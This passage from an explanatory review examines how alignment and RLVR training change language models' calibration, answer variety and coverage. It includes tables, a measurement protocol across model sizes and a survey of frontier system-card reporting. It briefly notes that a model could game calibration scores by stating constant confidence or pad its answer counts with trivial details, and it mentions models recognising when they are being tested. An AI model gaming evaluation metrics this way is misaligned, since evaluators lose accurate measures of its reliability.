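$$z - (z - c_a)^2 - \begin{cases}\lambda_1 (c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if right}\\ \lambda_2\, c_r^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

The second term is the Brier penalty. The last term makes the best-scoring confidence slightly lower than the model's true chance of being right, which may help offset overconfidence on unfamiliar material. The table compares models trained with ordinary RLVR to models trained with this reward.

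| Model | Questions | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, new reward | ECE, RLVR | ECE, new reward | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 56.5% | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| | Other | 47.6% | 47.3% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.1% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| | Other | 47.2% | 51.6% | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
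| Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5% | 56.7% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| | Other | 40.5% | 43.3% | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Improving calibration lowered accuracy on mathematics by half a point or less for the two Qwen models and by almost three points for the Llama model. On other questions, two of the three models became more accurate than they were after ordinary RLVR. A lower ECE can still be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on the other questions fell to 0.16, but its AUROC was only 0.54, so the model had mostly learned to be less confident in general rather than to recognise its mistakes.

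### Hidden on some questions, missing on others

Lee and Lee also trained a separate estimator to predict how likely the ordinary RLVR models' answers were to be right. On mathematics, its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the model's stated confidence. The responses therefore contained signs of error that the stated confidence did not reflect, although some of the improvement may have come from the estimator's own knowledge. On the other questions, the estimator's AUROC was only 0.57 for Qwen3-8B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, so a remedy that rescales confidence would have little signal to use there.

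The evidence for hidden variety is strongest for short creative requests, where a prompt can recover much of that variety. None of these experiments tested whether a different prompt or temperature could recover the programming solutions that some models no longer found in 1,024 attempts after RLVR.

The simple remedies still reduce the practical harm for people who know about them. A researcher who needs varied story ideas can ask for a list, and a developer with access to a model's probabilities can fit a temperature. But most people ask for one answer at the default settings, and they can't tell from an accuracy score that they might need to do anything else.

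## How to measure the costs across model sizes

Evaluators need several measures of these costs, because the same training can worsen a model's calibration, improve its coverage and leave its accuracy unchanged. Which measures they choose depends partly on whether the developer provides the model's token probabilities or only its answers.

| Measure | What it registers | Access needed | Cost in samples | How it can mislead |
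|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Probability of the right answer, or of what a person really wrote | Token probabilities | None, one pass per answer | Mixes accuracy with calibration; a few extreme misses can dominate |
| ECE | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Token probabilities, samples or stated confidence | One pass, or about 16 samples per question if confidence means agreement | Zero for a model that always states its average accuracy; falls as accuracy rises |
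| AUROC | Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | Same as ECE | Same as ECE, with enough mistakes to compare | Ignores how inflated the confidence is |
| Distinct valid answers | Variety that someone could use | Samples and a validity check | 10 to 100 per prompt | Depends on how the evaluator groups answers; ignores proportions |
| Pass@k | Problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts | Samples and an answer check | More than $k$ per problem | Counts lucky guesses |
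| Cover@τ | Problems solved at some minimum rate | Samples and an answer check | About 100 per problem for τ = 0.2 | Ignores rare solutions |
| Divergence from a target | Whether answers come in the right proportions | Token probabilities of the options, or samples | One pass, or hundreds of samples per question | Rescaling hides invalid answers; small samples inflate it |

Someone who can only collect answers can still estimate everything here except log loss, but small samples can bias the results as well as making them noisy. Suppose a model's probabilities match a target exactly on a question with $m$ options. If the evaluator estimates those probabilities from $n$ samples, the measured Jensen–Shannon divergence still averages about

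$$\frac{m-1}{8n}$$

With six options and 20 samples, sampling error adds 0.03 to the measured divergence, more than a third of the average divergence that Sorensen and colleagues found in base models. With 200 samples, it adds 0.003. A base model tested with 200 samples and an aligned model tested with 20 would therefore seem to differ even if they were identical.

### A protocol for paired models

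Canale sets out a protocol for measuring how the effort of making models safe grows with model size. Most of its design also works for measuring distributional costs, and the experiments by Sorensen and colleagues provide much of the rest.

1. Choose at least five sizes that span a factor of 100, with a base model at each and the same pretraining data throughout. The Pythia family has 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and its developers used the same text in the same order for all of them. Qwen2.5 goes up to 72 billion, but its sizes also differ in architecture and pretraining settings. Leave out any model too small to do the task at all.
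2. Align every base model with one recipe, until each reaches the same safety target. Canale's target includes a limit on refusals of harmless requests, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. Save checkpoints along the way, because identical settings can undertrain some sizes. Sorensen and colleagues found after their main experiments that a smaller batch size alone would have given significantly better distributional alignment and more distinct valid answers.
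3. Try the same number of prompt formats on the base and aligned models, including formats with solved examples, and pick the best for each on questions outside the test. In the steerability tests by Sorensen and colleagues, only the aligned models had a choice of formats, which could make the loss look smaller than it was.
4. Sample at several temperatures. Sorensen and colleagues used eight, from 0.5 to 10, in their test of valid answers. The result at temperature 1 describes the distribution that training produced, and the result at each model's best temperature shows how much a user could recover by changing a setting.
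5. Discard answers below a quality threshold before counting how many differ. If a language model does the judging, use the same judge at every size and check some of its decisions against human grades.
6. Give both models in a pair the same number of samples and the same length limit.
7. Compare models at matched accuracy as well as on the full test.
8. Calculate intervals by resampling the prompts, not just the answers to each prompt, since 100 answers to one prompt say little about other prompts.
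9. Publish the main measures and the analysis plan before running the tests. Seven measures at five sizes make 35 comparisons, and almost two of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The evaluator can roughly match accuracy across model sizes by giving larger models harder questions, but has to use a separate model to rank the questions by difficulty. Matta and colleagues show that selecting questions by the tested model's own mistakes makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, because its accuracy on the questions it got wrong is zero by definition.

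Both models in a pair should answer the same questions. If alignment training has changed accuracy, the evaluator can also compare the base model with the saved checkpoint closest to it in accuracy.

### How many sizes are enough

Intervals over prompts show how precisely a study has measured particular models. They don't show whether a trend would hold at another size, because each model has peculiarities that affect every prompt. Canale therefore recommends resampling the sizes too, and gives a formula for the precision of a fitted trend. Restated for the change in cost per tenfold increase in size, the 95% interval is plus or minus

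$$\frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{R\,\sqrt{\dfrac{m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, $R$ is the number of tenfold increases they span, and $\sigma$ is the typical distance of the measured costs from the fitted line. The multiplier $t_{m-2}$ comes from Student's t distribution and is about 3.2 for five sizes and 12.7 for three.

| Sizes | Range | 95% interval |
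|---|---|---|
| Seven | Factor of 100 | ±1.5σ |
| Five | Factor of 100 | ±2.0σ |
| Three | Factor of 100 | ±9.0σ |
| Three | 7 to 32 billion parameters | ±27σ |

The last row is roughly the OLMo-2 comparison in Sui's study of fiction. Three such models can differ significantly from each other, but they are far too few to estimate a trend for other sizes. Sui's evidence is stronger than that one comparison because the cost fell in all three model families, but its slope is not a sound basis for extrapolation.

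Canale also recommends allowing the capability cost to be negative, since alignment training sometimes improves a score. The evaluator should fit the cost itself rather than its logarithm, which is undefined for negative values.

Even a well-designed study may not settle every question. Canale's pilot on Qwen2.5 left the trend undetermined for two of the four safety problems.

### An invented case

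The numbers in this table are made up. Each cell gives the result before and after alignment training.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Distinct valid answers in 100 | Pass@100 on programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 35% → 36% | 0.04 → 0.55 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 20 → 24 | 22% → 27% |
| 2 billion | 45% → 45% | 0.04 → 0.48 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 26 → 25 | 36% → 41% |
| 7 billion | 56% → 57% | 0.03 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.66 | 32 → 24 | 51% → 55% |
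| 20 billion | 68% → 68% | 0.03 → 0.28 | 0.76 → 0.68 | 37 → 22 | 67% → 70% |
| 70 billion | 80% → 81% | 0.03 → 0.16 | 0.78 → 0.70 | 40 → 20 | 81% → 83% |

Alignment training doesn't reduce accuracy at any model size. Measured only by ECE, its distributional cost seems to almost disappear with scale, since the rise in ECE shrinks from 0.51 to 0.13 as the models grow. But AUROC falls by 0.08 at every size, and the change in the number of distinct valid answers goes from a gain of 4 to a loss of 20, worsening by about 12 for each tenfold increase in size. Coverage improves at every size.

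The fall in ECE comes from rising accuracy. The aligned models' implied average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) rises from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. Suppose the evaluator gives each aligned model questions chosen so that it gets 57% right, and average confidence stays between 0.93 and 0.96. ECE would then be between 0.36 and 0.39 at every size, and the apparent benefit of scale would disappear.

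Variety can fall while coverage improves. The largest model may have stopped giving unusual replies to open-ended requests while still finding correct programs. Testing at other temperatures would help explain the loss of variety. If the largest aligned model gave 36 distinct valid answers at a temperature of 1.4, most of the loss would come from the default temperature, and a user could undo it by changing that setting.

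Combining these columns into one "alignment tax" requires deciding how many distinct answers are worth a hundredth of a point of ECE, which depends on the user. A programmer who tests many attempts is better off with the aligned model at every size. Someone who generates varied training data is better off with the aligned model at 0.7 billion parameters, but loses half the useful answers by using it at 70 billion.

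### Proposals to report more than accuracy

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the most direct proposal for changing evaluation practice. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score alongside the main score, and every major leaderboard to add a calibration column. They also want reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a methodological flaw, comparable to leaving out basic training settings.

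Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one signals which answers are likely to be wrong. People act on confident mistakes, such as invented court decisions or wrong drug doses. In a chain of AI agents, one agent's overconfident error becomes the next agent's input. Researchers also use models to grade other models, write training data and choose which examples to label, and all three can go wrong if the model's confidence is misleading. Developers improve what they measure, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense expect calibration to keep getting worse until developers measure it.

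Matta and colleagues' position paper contains no new experiments, but the practical part of its argument is convincing. Machine translation researchers already have systems that estimate translation quality without a reference translation. These estimates could serve as confidence scores, but papers rarely report such scores alongside accuracy. Matta and colleagues mention that Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, already reports calibration error as a central result.

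The two papers disagree about AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less interpretable than a calibration score and less useful in deployment, because it ignores the confidence values. Matta and colleagues think calibration alone is inadequate. Leaving AUROC out would be a mistake, because ECE often improved after RLVR while AUROC got worse.

Matta and colleagues also propose testing whether a model's confidence figures are consistent with each other. Once a model has the answer to the first step of a two-step question, it should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. Confidence based on agreement among samples broke this rule on 31% of questions. Stated confidence broke it on only 4.9%, mainly because the stated figures were close to 100% for everything, which leaves little room for inconsistency. A consistency score therefore needs to be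 read alongside other measures.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider a calibration column compatible with Kalai and colleagues' proposed penalty for wrong answers. Neither change would measure the cost of alignment training unless developers also published the base model's score, and neither would detect a loss of variety or coverage.

### The case against more measures

Most people ask a chatbot one question and want one good answer. They don't care how many different answers it would give in 100 attempts, so a developer might reasonably focus on improving the first answer. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that good single answers and a good output distribution are fundamentally in tension, in which case developers may need a separate model for each.

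This is a good argument for giving variety and coverage less prominence in a general assistant's results. It is a weaker argument for giving calibration less prominence, because a person who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with and relies on the model to indicate doubt.

Variation is also unwanted in many tasks. A model that gives ten different drug doses in reply to the same question is dangerous. The measure should therefore count distinct answers only on requests with many good answers, with a separate test of whether the model is consistent on questions with one right answer. A target distribution handles both cases without this split, since the target for a factual question puts all its weight on the right answer.

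The cost of sampling depends heavily on the number and length of the responses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for Astra, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for Fable. At that rate, 100 short answers to each of 100 prompts, at 300 tokens per answer, would cost $120. But 200 attempts at each of 100 hard problems, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, would cost $16,000, which is a minor expense for a frontier developer but a significant one for a university group.

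Limited budgets already constrain this research. Matta and colleagues cut their calibration test from 1,500 questions to 200 when they added nine more models. Human judgment is even harder to scale. Sorensen and colleagues had four people check each answer to open-ended requests, but had the budget to do this for only one of their three model families. Any two raters agreed 73% of the time.

Developers could also game the new scores. A model can lower its ECE by stating the same confidence every time, but reporting AUROC alongside ECE makes this harder because a constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5. A model can also raise its count of distinct answers by adding trivial details, which a good grouping rule ignores. Log loss is more resistant because it is a strictly proper score, though a developer can still train on the test questions, as with accuracy.

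### What frontier developers report

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF is still the notable exception. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no other such comparison in their review of nine model families, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Their review doesn't cover the system cards (the safety and capability reports that accompany a release) for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

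OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6.2 Astra emphasises scores on professional and scientific tasks. It compares Astra with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are also aligned models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card's safety highlights, which cover hacking ability, AI self-improvement, refusals and signs that the model knows when it is being tested. The quoted highlights include no measure of calibration, diversity or coverage and no comparison with a base model.

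The system card for Fable 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with it. Anthropic means that the model overestimated how new its ideas were. This is a judgment about the quality of those ideas, not a comparison of the model's numerical confidence with its accuracy.

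*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, uses "calibration" in another sense. It means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing, and is one of several aspects of honesty. A developer can assess that behaviour without calculating an expected calibration error (ECE).

The public highlights for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 contain no ECE, diversity score, pass@k curve or base-model comparison, but launch pages and highlights can't establish that the full cards also omit these measures. For Gemini 4, it is undetermined whether even the highlights omit them.

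### Testing without the base model

Without access to the base model, an outside researcher can measure how an aligned model behaves but not how alignment training changed it. If the aligned model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15, the base model's ECE could have been 0.02 or already close to 0.15. Comparing successive releases doesn't solve this, because they may differ in pretraining as well as alignment training.

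Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Mythos has fewer restrictions. Comparing them would therefore show the effect of the safeguards, not of alignment training. The safeguards can also complicate a test of Fable alone. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 falls back to an older model, Opus 4.8, when its cybersecurity safeguards require it, so repeated answers to a security question could come from two different models.

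Sorensen and colleagues point out that many companies restrict access to their base models. Companies also rarely publish parameter counts for closed models, so outsiders can't compare them by size. Studies of open model families avoid both problems, but Canale warns that behaviours first seen in frontier models may not appear in them.

Developers have both the base and aligned versions of their own models and could publish the comparison without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's calibration. They could also let an outside evaluator run the tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, so outside access to unreleased models is already possible. With similar access to base models, an independent group could run the paired protocol on several sizes of one developer's models and publish only the differences.
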